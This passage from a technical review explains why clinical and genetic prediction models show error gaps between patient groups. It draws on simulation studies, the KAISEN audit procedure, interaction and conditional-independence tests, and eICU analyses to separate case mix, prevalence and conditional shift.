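The irreducible error depends on prevalence and on how much patients' risks vary with their features. In the 90/60 example, prevalence contributes 0.25 in both groups, and the variation in risk subtracts 0.16 in group 1 but only 0.01 in group 2. Either effect can easily mask the other. In a group with a prevalence of 10 percent, a model that gives every patient a risk of 10 percent has a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the best model in group 1, where the test is reliable. A low Brier score in a group may therefore only mean that the disease is rare there.

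Error rates at a threshold have the same problem. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in these rates often reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. This is a strong objection to treating every error gap as a fault in the model, but a less persuasive reason to leave the gap alone, because the risk distributions depend on which features are in the record, and whoever chose those features may have had one group in mind.

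The causal analysis is limited because it describes ideal models, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that poor models can pass the same checks. Under covariate shift, even a bad pooled model makes the same prediction for patients with the same features, so matching on the features removes its error gap. That gap might still be due to a poor fit in the range of feature values where most of one group's patients fall. A developer who attributed the whole gap to case mix would overlook an error that could be fixed.

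Selection can also make the records unrepresentative of the patients whom the model will serve. Suppose that patients with certain features have a 20 percent risk in both groups. If the records include all of these patients from one group, but all of the sick and only half of the healthy from the other, the recorded risks are 20 and 33 percent. This difference looks like conditional shift, and a group-aware model would reproduce it. According to Pfohl and colleagues, the best group-aware model stays correct if selection depends only on the features and the group. If selection also depends on the outcome, the model can be wrong in the wider population, and no one could detect the error from the records alone.

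### When the features reveal the group

A pooled model can sometimes infer a patient's group from the features. A chest X-ray, for example, contains many clues to a patient's sex. If the features identify the group almost with certainty, $w_a(x)$ is close to 1 for nearly every patient in group $a$, and the misfit formula gives an excess error close to zero. With a risk difference of 0.2, a patient whose features imply a 95 percent probability of belonging to their own group has an excess error of 0.0001. The pooled model then behaves like a group-aware model, whatever caused the groups to differ. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that matching on the features is enough to account for a gap in this case, just as it is under covariate shift. Any difference in irreducible error between the groups remains.

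Features vary widely in how well they reveal a patient's group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained neural networks to predict sex, age group, race or skin type from medical images. The AUROC for sex was 0.64 from retinal photographs, but 0.98 and 0.99 in two collections of chest X-rays. For race (White or non-White), it was 0.94 and 0.95 in the same two collections. Even a high AUROC does not mean near-certainty about each patient, so some misfit can remain. Still, leaving race out of the inputs probably makes much less difference for a model that uses X-rays than for one that uses age and a few blood tests.

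Jones and colleagues then created a conditional shift by relabelling a random 25 percent of the diseased patients in one group of each training set as healthy, to mimic underdiagnosis. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels. The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUROC for predicting a patient's group was below 0.9, but above that, accuracy fell mainly in the mislabelled group.

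The weighted average predicts this pattern. The other group's correct labels dilute the false ones unless the images reveal the group, in which case the model learns a separate relationship for the mislabelled group, including the error. However, every case with an AUROC above 0.9 came from chest X-rays and every case below it from skin or retinal images, so some other property of the X-ray datasets could be responsible. In one of those datasets, accuracy also fell in the group with correct labels. The suggested reason is that learning separate relationships for women and men left the model with fewer patients for each.

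The misfit formula and the mislabelling experiment have opposite implications for whether a model should be able to tell groups apart. If the groups' true risks differ, a model that can tell them apart keeps its predictions for the minority from being pulled toward the majority's average. But if the recorded risks differ because of false labels, which would look the same in the training data, that model's predictions for the minority reflect the full labelling error.

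The same tension affects methods that try to remove group information from what a neural network learns. They push $w_a(x)$ back towards the group's overall share, which brings the misfit back. Jones and Glocker prove that if future patients come from the same distribution as the training data, removing group information that the model would otherwise use also removes some information relevant to the outcome. Such a method can help only if the link between group and outcome is an artefact of the training data that will be absent when doctors use the model.

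## Simulations that vary one cause at a time

In patient records, the four causes usually occur together. In a simulation, researchers generate the patients themselves, so they can change one cause while holding the others fixed. They can then test whether conditional shift is enough to produce an error gap and how it interacts with the other causes. Because they choose the size of the shift, a simulation can't show how large it is in real patients.

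The most systematic simulation comes from genetics. Kumar and Cui (2026), in *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, predicted a trait from genetic variants, which are places in the DNA where people differ. They started from artificial genotypes for five ancestry groups (African, Admixed American, East Asian, European and South Asian). Each dataset combined Europeans with one other group and had 100,000 people and 3,000 variants. The trait of each person was

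$$Y = \sum_{j} G_j\,\beta_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $G_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), $\beta_j$ is the effect of one copy, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In the main experiments, the variants accounted for half of the variation in the trait, a heritability of 0.5.

Each cause has its own setting in the simulation, which can be changed without changing the others. For representation, Kumar and Cui set the minority's share at 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent. Conditional shift depends on how closely the variants' effects in Europeans match their effects in the minority. The correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of effects ranged from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) in steps of 0.2. Case mix depends on how common each variant is, and therefore on which minority group is combined with the Europeans. Admixed Americans were genetically closest to Europeans,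 followed by South Asians, East Asians and Africans. Prevalence plays no role in the main experiments because the trait is a quantity like height.

### Where the gap appears and why

Kumar and Cui trained neural networks on all groups together, on each group separately, and by transfer learning, which first trains a model on Europeans and then adjusts it with data from the minority group. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the trait that the predictions explain, and counted any difference of at least 0.01 as a gap.

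The pooled model had an error gap between the groups when the minority share was 10 to 40 percent and the correlation between the groups' feature effects was 0 to 0.8. The gap nearly vanished when the groups had equal shares or identical effects. Separate models for each group had a gap at the same minority shares, but at every correlation, including 1.

The misfit formula predicts where the pooled gap should close. Take a linear model with unlimited data that cannot tell the groups apart, and suppose that the variants vary equally in both groups. If $\lambda$ is the minority's share and $h^2$ the heritability, misfit lowers $R^2$ by $2h^2(1-\rho)(1-\lambda)^2$ in the minority and by $2h^2(1-\rho)\lambda^2$ in the majority. The difference is

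$$\text{gap} = 2h^2(1-\rho)(1-2\lambda),$$

which is zero if $\rho = 1$ or $\lambda = 0.5$. With a heritability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 and a 40 percent share, the gap is already 0.04. A threshold of 0.01 therefore marks where a gap exists but gives little idea of its size.

A model can have equal error in both groups and still predict poorly for both. With equal shares and unrelated effects, this linear model would have an $R^2$ of 0.25 in both groups, half of what a group-aware model could reach.

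The neural networks seem to have avoided this, because their accuracy for Europeans varied by less than 10 percent across all shares and correlations. Kumar and Cui suggest that the Europeans, who always numbered at least 50,000, already provided enough data. That can't be the whole explanation, because more data does not remove misfit. A more likely reason is that the genotypes reveal ancestry. Gao and Cui (2024), in *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries*, used 500 variants from the same kind of artificial data, and their figures imply that variant frequencies differed between Europeans and the other groups by 9 to 19 percentage points on average. With differences of this size across 3,000 variants, a neural network can identify a person's group almost with certainty and apply different effects to each group.

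If so, the minority's main problem was that it had too few people for the network to learn its effects. Data from Europeans can make up for this only as far as the effects are similar. The gap would also close at equal shares or identical effects under this explanation, but the implication for developers is different, because collecting more patients in the same proportions would help with scarcity but not with misfit. The experiment cannot separate the two because the total stayed at 100,000, so raising the minority's share from 10 to 50 percent also raised its number from 10,000 to 50,000.

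When each group has a separate model, the minority's model is trained without European data, so its accuracy does not depend on whether the effects are similar in Europeans. The gap between the two models comes from the number of people each is trained on. At a 10 percent minority share, the minority's model had 7,500 people from whom to learn 3,000 effects, and the European model had 67,500. The remaining quarter of each group was used for testing. When the effects are identical in both groups, a pooled model can learn them from all 75,000 people, so splitting the data creates a gap that pooling avoids.

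Transfer learning beat both the pooled model and separate models for the minority in most of the simulated settings. Its advantage over the pooled model was largest when the minority was small and its effects differed from those in Europeans, while its advantage over separate models was largest when the minority was small and the effects were similar, since a model trained on Europeans is then a good starting point.

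Gao and Cui's earlier simulations give a sense of the size of these effects. Their datasets had 10,000 Europeans and 2,000 people from another group, and the outcome was a disease. They tied the correlation of effects to genetic distance, so case mix and conditional shift mostly increased together. But two of the datasets with African ancestry had the same heritability and group sizes and differed in the correlation. Half of the people in each group had the disease, so prevalence was equal too. The AUROCs were:

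| | Europeans, correlation 0.54 | Africans, correlation 0.54 | Europeans, correlation 0.36 | Africans, correlation 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Pooled neural network | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Separate neural networks | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Lowering the correlation widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.15 for the pooled logistic regression and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the pooled network, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 for the separate models. Logistic regression fits a single effect for each variant and cannot adjust it by group, which may be why its gap grew more than the network's. For the African group, the pooled network was better than a separate network at the higher correlation but slightly worse at the lower one.

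Case mix mattered little in Kumar and Cui's experiments. The results followed much the same pattern whichever group they combined with Europeans. Results for the African and Admixed American datasets, the furthest from Europeans and the closest to them, had a correlation of 0.97. The pattern also held at a heritability of 0.25 and for a yes-or-no disease in 10,000 people. However, a correlation stays high even if every $R^2$ in one dataset is lower by the same amount, so the high correlation is better evidence for a common pattern than for case mix having no effect. The experiments also did not test for the sensitivity gaps that case mix can produce, because neither $R^2$ nor AUROC uses a threshold.

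### When the recorded variants are only markers

To keep case mix and conditional shift separate, Kumar and Cui assume that all 3,000 variants directly cause differences in the trait. The two are harder to separate in real genetic data. As Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026) explain in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, the variants that studies link to a trait are usually markers, which predict the trait because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby causal variant.

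The correlation between a genetic marker and the causal variant differs between populations. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, give the example of a marker whose squared correlation with the causal variant is 0.8 in one population and 0.6 in another. The marker then explains 25 percent less of the variation in the trait in the second population, even though the causal variant has the same effect in both. If the data include the marker but not the causal variant, this produces conditional shift, as with the unrecorded asbestos exposure in the earlier example.

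Scores can be much less accurate in other ancestry groups even when the causal variants have the same effects in every group. Wang, Guo and colleagues simulated traits with identical effects across groups for participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and built scores from about 313,000 Europeans. The scores were 91 percent as accurate in South Asians as in other Europeans, 77 percent as accurate in East Asians and 46 percent as accurate in people of African ancestry. A calculation that treated the markers as the causes predicted about twice the accuracy found in the African group. Increasing the number of Europeans from 100,000 to 300,000 made the scores more accurate in every group but left the relative accuracies unchanged.

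Real traits may well resemble this simulation more than the middle of Kumar and Cui's grid. In *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) used data from people of mixed ancestry to estimate how similar causal effects are in people of African and European ancestry. For 47 of 53 traits, they estimated a correlation of 0.98. At that value, a pooled model in Kumar and Cui's experiments would have almost no gap. But the scores that Hu and colleagues built from white British participants explained less than half as much variation in people of mostly West African ancestry.

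Markers probably account for much of this loss, though not equally in all groups. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* attributes 82 percent of the loss in African ancestries to differences in how variants are inherited together and how common they are, but only 34 percent in East Asian ancestries and 25 percent in South Asian ancestries. Accuracy in real data also follows a less regular pattern than a simulated grid suggests. In *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that genetic distance from the training sample poorly predicted a score's accuracy for a given person, and that socioeconomic measures predicted it about as well.

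The assumption that every feature is a cause is no safer outside genetics. Many entries in a patient's record, such as a blood test or a previous diagnosis, are markers of an illness rather than causes of it. A hospital whose records omit the causes should therefore not rely on Kumar and Cui's finding that case mix matters little, because a group difference in those causes would appear in its data as conditional shift.

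### Better risk estimates can still mean lower sensitivity

Pfohl and colleagues also tested their causal settings in simulations, with two groups and a single feature. For each setting, they trained models on 50,000 simulated patients and tested them on another 20,000. They compared pooled and group-aware models by log loss, where lower is better. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome.

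Adding group membership improved log loss overall and within each group in every setting with conditional shift, including label shift, except one where the groups' feature values differed so much that the feature already identified the group. It brought no such improvement when the groups differed only in case mix, where theory predicts no benefit.

Sensitivity and specificity behaved less predictably, and often one rose while the other fell. The simulated presentation shift shows how this happens. The groups are equally large, and half of the patients in each have the disease. In group 1, the feature averages 1 in healthy patients and 0 in sick ones, while in group 2 it averages −1 in healthy patients and 1 in sick ones. The standard deviation is 1 throughout. At a threshold of 50 percent, the best possible pooled model flags everyone whose feature is above −0.5. The best group-aware model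 flags patients below 0.5 in group 1 and above 0 in group 2. The normal distribution then gives these results:

| | Pooled model | Group-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, group 1 | 69% | 69% |
| Sensitivity, group 2 | 93% | 84% |
| Specificity, group 1 | 7% | 69% |
| Specificity, group 2 | 69% | 84% |

The group-aware model is better for both groups, but sensitivity alone doesn't show this because it is no higher in group 1 and lower in group 2. The improvement appears in net benefit, which Pfohl and colleagues also report. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with false positives weighted according to the threshold. At a threshold of 50 percent, the weight is 1, and net benefit rises from −0.12 to 0.19 in group 1 and from 0.31 to 0.34 in group 2. In the simulations, net benefit improved along with log loss. Sensitivity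 and specificity each still differ by 15 percentage points between the groups because the feature separates sick from healthy patients less well in group 1.

This is an extreme case of conditional shift, since a high value of the feature suggests health in one group and disease in the other. Real differences can be far smaller, such as the difference in the slope for diabetes between women and men. The simulations show that knowing the group can help, but a hospital should not expect improvements anywhere near this large.

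Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found a similar mismatch between risk estimates and error rates. They tested the KAISEN procedure, which checks clinical models for error gaps, on three cohorts for each of 16 simulated diseases, or 48 runs. Recalibrating the model separately for each insurance group improved calibration in 33 runs, but it reduced the largest gap in true or false positive rates in only 19 and increased that gap in 28.

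### Automatic diagnosis of the cause

KAISEN is also meant to identify the cause of a gap automatically. Roy and colleagues created gaps in some datasets by inflating certain features for a disadvantaged group without changing the patients' true risk. In others, they switched about 40 percent of uninsured patients' recorded outcomes between sick and healthy, compared with about 4 percent in the datasets without an added fault.

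Both faults produce conditional shift as defined here. With the first fault, the same recorded features correspond to a different risk in the disadvantaged group. With the second, if errors are equally likely in both directions, patients with a true risk of 20 percent have a recorded risk of 44 percent if they are uninsured and 22 percent otherwise. A hospital therefore could not tell from evidence of conditional shift alone whether it needs to correct its features or its outcomes.

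KAISEN measures how much the predictions change when it replaces the suspect features with values typical of a reference group. It also measures how much further the predictions are from the recorded outcomes in the affected group than elsewhere. It then compares both measurements with those from a matching dataset without the added fault, and selects whichever of the two causes has the measurement that increased more.

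KAISEN's rule worked in all 144 test cases with one fault or none. Roy and colleagues then put both faults into all 48 runs. KAISEN identified the features as the cause in 21 runs and the outcomes in 27. Because the rule allows only one answer, it missed one of the two causes every time. Roy and colleagues recommend treating its answer as a ranking of possible explanations.

Benchmarks that simulate each cause separately can hide how the causes interact. *FairSelect* (2026) simulates scarcity and group-specific relationships between features and outcomes as separate biases, so that it can match each to a remedy. In Kumar and Cui's experiments, the damage from each depended on the other, so a remedy chosen for one may work less well when both are present.

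KAISEN did worse when Roy and colleagues gave it the wrong features to check. The model had a feature problem in all 48 runs, but KAISEN found no material disparity in 36 and attributed the problem to the outcomes in the other 12. Its output did not indicate that it had checked the wrong features. A hospital would also have no matching dataset without the fault for comparison.

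## Testing whether the relationship differs between groups

Researchers set the risks in a simulation, but patient records contain only outcomes. Two groups with equal risks will still have somewhat different death rates by chance. To find conditional shift in real data, researchers need a test that distinguishes a true difference in risk from the effects of chance, case mix and prevalence.

### Regression with interaction terms

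The usual test is a logistic regression that includes group membership $A$ (0 or 1) and its product with each feature:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,A)}{P(Y=0\mid x,A)} = \beta_0 + \beta^\top x + \gamma_0 A + A\,\gamma^\top x.$$

Here $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ are the intercept and slopes in group 0, and $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma$ are the amounts by which the intercept and slopes differ in group 1. Statisticians call the products of $A$ with the features interaction terms. The case-mix hypothesis implies that $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma$ are both zero, while the prevalence hypothesis implies only that $\gamma$ is zero. So only a difference in slopes is evidence against both hypotheses.

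The likelihood-ratio test compares two versions of the regression, one with the terms in question and one without them. The likelihood $L$ of a fitted model is the probability that it assigns to the outcomes in the data. The test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\left(\log L_{\text{with}} - \log L_{\text{without}}\right).$$

Extra terms never worsen the fit to the same data, so $\Lambda$ is never negative. If the extra coefficients are zero and there are enough patients, $\Lambda$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra coefficient. With one extra coefficient, $\Lambda$ then exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5 percent of the time.

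Suppose a study gives the diagnostic test from the earlier example, which is right for 90 percent of patients in group 1 and 60 percent in group 2, to 100 patients from each group. Half of each group test positive, and the outcomes match these percentages exactly. Without the interaction, the regression gives a risk of 75 percent after a positive result and 25 percent after a negative one, and its log-likelihood is −112.5. With the interaction, it recovers the true risks, and its log-likelihood is −99.8. The statistic is 25.3, which would almost never happen by chance. With 20 patients per group and the same percentages, the statistic would be only 5.1.

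Whether slopes differ between groups can depend on whether risk is measured as a probability or as log-odds. Suppose that smoking raises the risk of a disease from 10 to 20 percent in one group and from 30 to 40 percent in another. The increase is 10 percentage points in both, so there is no interaction between smoking and group on the probability scale. But smoking multiplies the odds by 2.25 in the first group and by 1.56 in the second, so a logistic regression has different slopes. A difference in log-odds can also be too small to matter as a probability. Risks of 21 and 42 percent differ by 1 in log-odds, but so do risks of 0.1 and 0.27 percent. The scale affects how a conditional shift is divided between intercept and slopes, but not whether there is a shift, because two risks that are equal as probabilities are also equal as log-odds.

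The test also assumes that the regression formula is right. Suppose that in both groups the log-odds of a disease rise by 0.02 per year of age up to 60 and by 0.08 per year after. If most patients in one group are in their fifties and most in the other are in their seventies, a regression that fits a straight line for age will find different slopes, even though patients of the same age have the same risk in both groups. A case-mix difference then looks like conditional shift. An analyst can add a curve for age, but with dozens of features it isn't practical to check every curve and combination.

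### When a group has few patients

Interaction tests need many patients, and especially many outcomes, in the smaller group. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (Xu, Maity and Dubin, 2026) studied this problem with eICU, a large database of US intensive care patients. It compared hospital deaths among 37,043 Caucasian patients (the database's term) with deaths in three much smaller groups: 522 Asian patients (49 deaths), 943 Hispanic patients (68 deaths) and 467 Native American patients (42 deaths). With 67 predictors, each smaller group had about one death per predictor or fewer.

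Their model is

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,\text{minority})}{P(Y=0\mid x,\text{minority})} = \xi(x) + \alpha^\top x,$$

where $\xi(x)$ is the log-odds of death for Caucasian patients with the same features. Any machine learning method can estimate $\xi$, so the relationship in the majority can have any shape. Only the difference between the groups has to be linear. The coefficient in $\alpha$ for cardiac arrest, for example, is the part of the log-odds difference that goes with that diagnosis.

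The simplest approach is to estimate $\xi$ from the majority and then fit $\alpha$ to the minority's outcomes. This can fail completely when deaths are rare. If a group has five patients with some diagnosis and all of them survive, the likelihood keeps rising as the coefficient for that diagnosis falls towards minus infinity. With 67 predictors and about 50 deaths, a combination of features can also separate the patients who died from those who survived, which causes the same problem. The standard remedy is a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, but with so few deaths the penalty can outweigh the data. With or without the penalty, this approach doesn't correct for errors in the estimate of $\xi$, which carry over into $\alpha$.

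Xu and colleagues use an orthogonal estimator, which is barely affected by small errors in the majority model. To estimate the coefficient for a diagnosis, they first remove the part of the diagnosis that the other features predict. They then measure how strongly the remainder is associated with deaths beyond those the majority model predicts, and compare this association between the minority and the majority. If the majority model slightly underestimates the risk for some patients, deaths exceed its predictions in both groups. The method weights the groups so that these excesses cancel, which leaves the difference between the groups.

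The three methods gave very different results (standard errors in brackets):

| Group and diagnosis | With penalty | Without penalty | Orthogonal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American, overdose | 0 | Diverged | 1.22 (0.59) | 0.06 to 2.38 |
| Asian, cardiac arrest | 0 | Diverged | 1.00 (0.48) | 0.05 to 1.95 |
| Hispanic, diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 | 1.63 (2.82) | 2.36 (0.75) | 0.90 to 3.82 |

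Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The orthogonal estimates correspond to odds of death 3.4, 2.7 and 10.6 times those of comparable Caucasian patients. These higher odds are not visible in the overall death rates, which were 9.0 percent for Native American, 9.4 percent for Asian and 7.2 percent for Hispanic patients, all below the 9.8 percent for Caucasian patients.

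The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because few Asian patients came in with cardiac arrest. Of those 27 patients, 11 died (41 percent), compared with 21 percent of 2,968 Caucasian patients. At the Caucasian rate, about six would have died, so the result depends on about five extra deaths.

The published counts can be used for a rough check without the new method. The variance of a log-odds ratio is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the counts used to calculate it. Comparing patients with and without cardiac arrest in the two groups gives an unadjusted interaction of 1.08 (standard error 0.43). This is close to the orthogonal estimate, so the method did not create the difference. But with two fewer deaths among the 27 patients, the unadjusted estimate would have been 0.76 (standard error 0.44), and its 95 percent interval would have included zero.

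Xu and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a higher risk in the minority. Their p-values for overdose and cardiac arrest were 0.02, or about 0.04 in a two-sided test. They do not say how many diagnoses they examined. Even if they examined only the three in the table, the usual correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.017, and neither result would meet that threshold in a two-sided test. The ketoacidosis result is stronger and would remain significant after correction for about 30 two-sided tests, but the interval for its odds ratio is wide, from 2.5 to 46. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar findings for cardiac arrest and ketoacidosis, which make those two results somewhat more credible.

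In simulations, the orthogonal method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value 92 to 95 percent of the time, even when the majority model had the wrong shape. The unpenalised method's intervals did so as little as 77 percent of the time. But the simulations used minorities of 3,000 to 12,000 patients and only 20 features. The smallest simulated minority was three times as large as the largest minority in the eICU analysis, so the simulations are weak evidence that the intervals are reliable with 42 deaths and 67 predictors.

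### Tests that do not need a formula

If the case-mix hypothesis $Y \perp A \mid X$ is true, knowing a patient's group does not improve predictions from the features. A direct test is to train a pooled model and a group-aware model by any method and compare their log loss on held-out patients, whose data played no part in the training. For the best possible models, the difference in log loss is the conditional mutual information,

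$$I(Y;A\mid X) = E\left[\log P(Y\mid X,A) - \log P(Y\mid X)\right],$$

which is zero only if the case-mix hypothesis is true. In the 90/60 example, the log loss is 0.562 for the pooled model and 0.499 for the group-aware one, a difference of 0.063. Multiplying the unrounded difference by twice the 200 patients gives 25.3, the likelihood-ratio statistic from before. The two tests thus measure the same thing, but the regression test measures it in the training data and so has to allow for the extra coefficients. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, develop a way to estimate the conditional mutual information with flexible machine learning models. They also report limitations with small samples and poorly specified models.

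Differences in prevalence alone can give the group-aware model a lower loss, so a lower loss is not enough to show another cause. An analyst can check for this by giving the simpler model a separate intercept for each group, so that only differences in slopes can improve the predictions. Group membership may also stand in for something the pooled model fits badly, such as a curved effect of age. A lack of improvement is ambiguous too, because the smaller group may have too few patients for the group-aware model to learn how its risks differ.

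The test also works in reverse. Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess (2025), in *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects*, check whether the outcome helps predict which group a person belongs to, beyond what the features reveal. In the 90/60 example, half the patients with a positive test belong to group 1. That share is 60 percent among those who turn out to be sick and 20 percent among those who turn out to be healthy. Athey and colleagues designed their tests for treatment effects, but they apply to any division into two groups. The tests show whether a difference exists, but not its direction or size.

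Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, instead reweight one group so that its features have the same distribution as the other's. They then train a classifier to use features and outcomes together to tell the groups apart. If the risks are the same at every feature value, no classifier can be right more than half the time. In the 90/60 example, the best classifier would be right 65 percent of the time.

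Some tests miss even a large conditional shift. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes predicting both the outcome and the group from the features, then checking whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. This test is simple and works with any regression method, but it would miss the conditional shift in the 90/60 example, where accuracy differs by 30 points between the groups. The risk in group 1 is 15 points above the pooled prediction after a positive result and 15 points below it after a negative one, so the two differences cancel and the average correlation is exactly zero.

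Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) applied such tests to medical data in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They trained a classifier to predict each patient's site from the variables they wanted to hold fixed, weighted the patients to balance those variables between the two sites, and compared the weighted averages of another variable. They compared sites and hospital units, but the same procedure could compare two patient groups.

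Their first model identified skin conditions from photographs. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1 percentage point in US data and 13 points in 1,843 cases from Colombia. After age and sex were balanced, 3 of 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency between the sites. Images of the same condition in patients of the same age and sex also differed between the sites, which is presentation shift. These differences need not be in how the disease itself looked. Among older women with one type of skin growth, for example, the median case had three photographs in the US data and five in the Colombian data.

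In their second application, Schrouff and colleagues compared 17,641 patients in general intensive care units with 10,442 in cardiac units of the same Boston hospital. After balancing age, sex, other illnesses and treatments, they found no significant difference in how often patients stayed more than three days. They caution that such a result does not prove the relationship is the same, because the test's power to find a difference depends on the number and quality of the samples. The test also compares only averages.

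An overall test result does not show which patients have different risks. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, search for a region of the feature space, such as an age range combined with a diagnosis, where two groups' outcomes differ most. The search favours regions that contain many patients from both groups. It also penalises regions where the outcome still depends on the features, because the groups' case mixes could differ there. On partly simulated data, removing this penalty raised the error in estimated treatment effects from 1.73 to 3.77.

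In records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals, the search found a region where men died at a much higher rate than women. The patients in this region had diabetes but neither high blood pressure nor cerebrovascular disease, and were not Black. A standard search for patients with unusual death rates could not find this region because the death rate for men and women combined was not unusual. Xu and Vreeken treat such findings as hypotheses. A search that picks the largest difference among very many regions will find a difference even in random data, so the result needs confirmation in new patients.

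### Why every test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters prove that no test of $Y \perp A \mid X$ can work for all kinds of data if the features are continuous. A test is valid if its false positive rate stays at or below a chosen limit, say 5 percent, whenever $Y \perp A \mid X$ holds. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. If a test is valid for every possible distribution of the data, its power is at most 5 percent against every possible difference, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a difference at random 5 percent of the time. The theorem covers comparisons of two groups, and Lee and colleagues prove a version for studies that fix the group sizes in advance.

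*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that explains why. Two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. They are independent given the third variable's exact value, but they look strongly related to anyone who doesn't know to check that decimal place. Similarly, if a patient's group and outcome both depended on the thirtieth decimal place of a blood test, an apparent conditional shift would really be a case-mix difference, and an analyst would discover this only by knowing to check that digit.

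No doctor would take that possibility seriously, so some tests can still be trusted despite the theorem, but their power comes from assumptions about what is medically plausible. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several assumptions that make testing possible, including a regression formula with known structure, as in the interaction test, and distributions that change smoothly with the features, so that patients with nearly equal blood tests have nearly equal risks. The problem also disappears when the features take only a few values, because an analyst can then compare the groups separately at each value. But 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and most will contain no patients.

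*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) extends the result to a weaker kind of validity. Many common tests guarantee only that, for any given distribution, the false positive rate settles at or below 5 percent as the number of patients grows. Sutherland proves that such a test has barely more than 5 percent power against some differences, however large the sample. This limit is less severe than Shah and Peters's because, with enough patients, some tests of this kind have more than 5 percent power against every difference and almost certainly detect any difference above a chosen size.

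In practice, regression error is the more common problem. He and colleagues studied tests that, like Shah and Peters's, first predict each variable from the features. If both predictions are wrong in related ways, their errors are correlated even though the hypothesis is true. In one simulation, the false positive rate was 21 percent when the same features drove both the predictions and the dependence being tested, and 10 percent when different features drove each. Adding test patients without improving the predictions makes false positives more likely, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the prediction errors. A hospital with a million records and a crude risk model could easily mistake the model's poor fit for conditional shift.

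A test that gives more weight to some feature values can detect differences between groups that cancel out on average. But He and colleagues found that when training data are limited, choosing the weights to maximise power can make the test pick up prediction errors instead of real differences.

### Overlap, multiple testing and group labels

All these tests compare patients with the same or similar features, so the groups' features must overlap. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) notes that if a feature value never occurs in one group, any risk can be assigned to it there without contradicting the data. This problem is easy to miss in a regression, which extends each group's line to feature values that no patient in the group has. Weighting makes the problem easier to see but does not solve it. If a combination of features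 is 100 times as common in one group as in the other, each patient who has it in the second group may count as 100 patients, and a single death can determine the result. Lee and colleagues warn that such extreme weights can make their tests unstable.

Testing whether the relationship differs between groups gets harder with more features. Using more features makes the compared patients more alike, but it also leaves fewer patients to compare. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) describes such comparisons as still challenging in practice when there are many features.

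Testing many features or groups produces false findings by chance. With 67 features and three minority groups, there are 201 possible interactions, and about ten would have a p-value below 0.05 even if no risks differed. Schrouff and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent limit by the number of tests. In their KAISEN audits, Roy and colleagues used a less strict method that limits the expected share of findings that are false. They also chose the comparisons and the main model in advance. Neither correction helps if researchers report only their most striking results and not the number of tests they ran.

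Group labels can also hide differences. Suppose a minority label covers two equally large populations with risks of 5 and 15 percent, and majority patients with the same features have a risk of 10 percent. Both groups average 10 percent, so no test that uses this label will find a difference, although a pooled model is wrong for everyone in the minority. The lung cancer study in Hawaii found a 53 percent greater risk for Filipino men who smoked than for Japanese men who smoked, and the label "Asian" would have merged the two. Schrouff and colleagues add that recorded ethnicity, age and sex only approximate the attributes that matter.

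### From a detectable difference to an error gap

A difference between groups can have a very small p-value and still be too small to cause an error gap. For example, the hazard ratios for diabetes in the PREVENT study are 2.39 in women and 2.18 in men. This difference would be statistically significant with about 2,000 cardiovascular events in each of the four combinations of sex and diabetes. If the risk without diabetes is 5 percent for both sexes, the risk with diabetes is about 12 percent for women and 11 percent for men. If the sexes are equally common, a pooled model is off by half a percentage point. This adds about 0.00003 to the Brier score of patients with diabetes, whose irreducible error is about 0.10.

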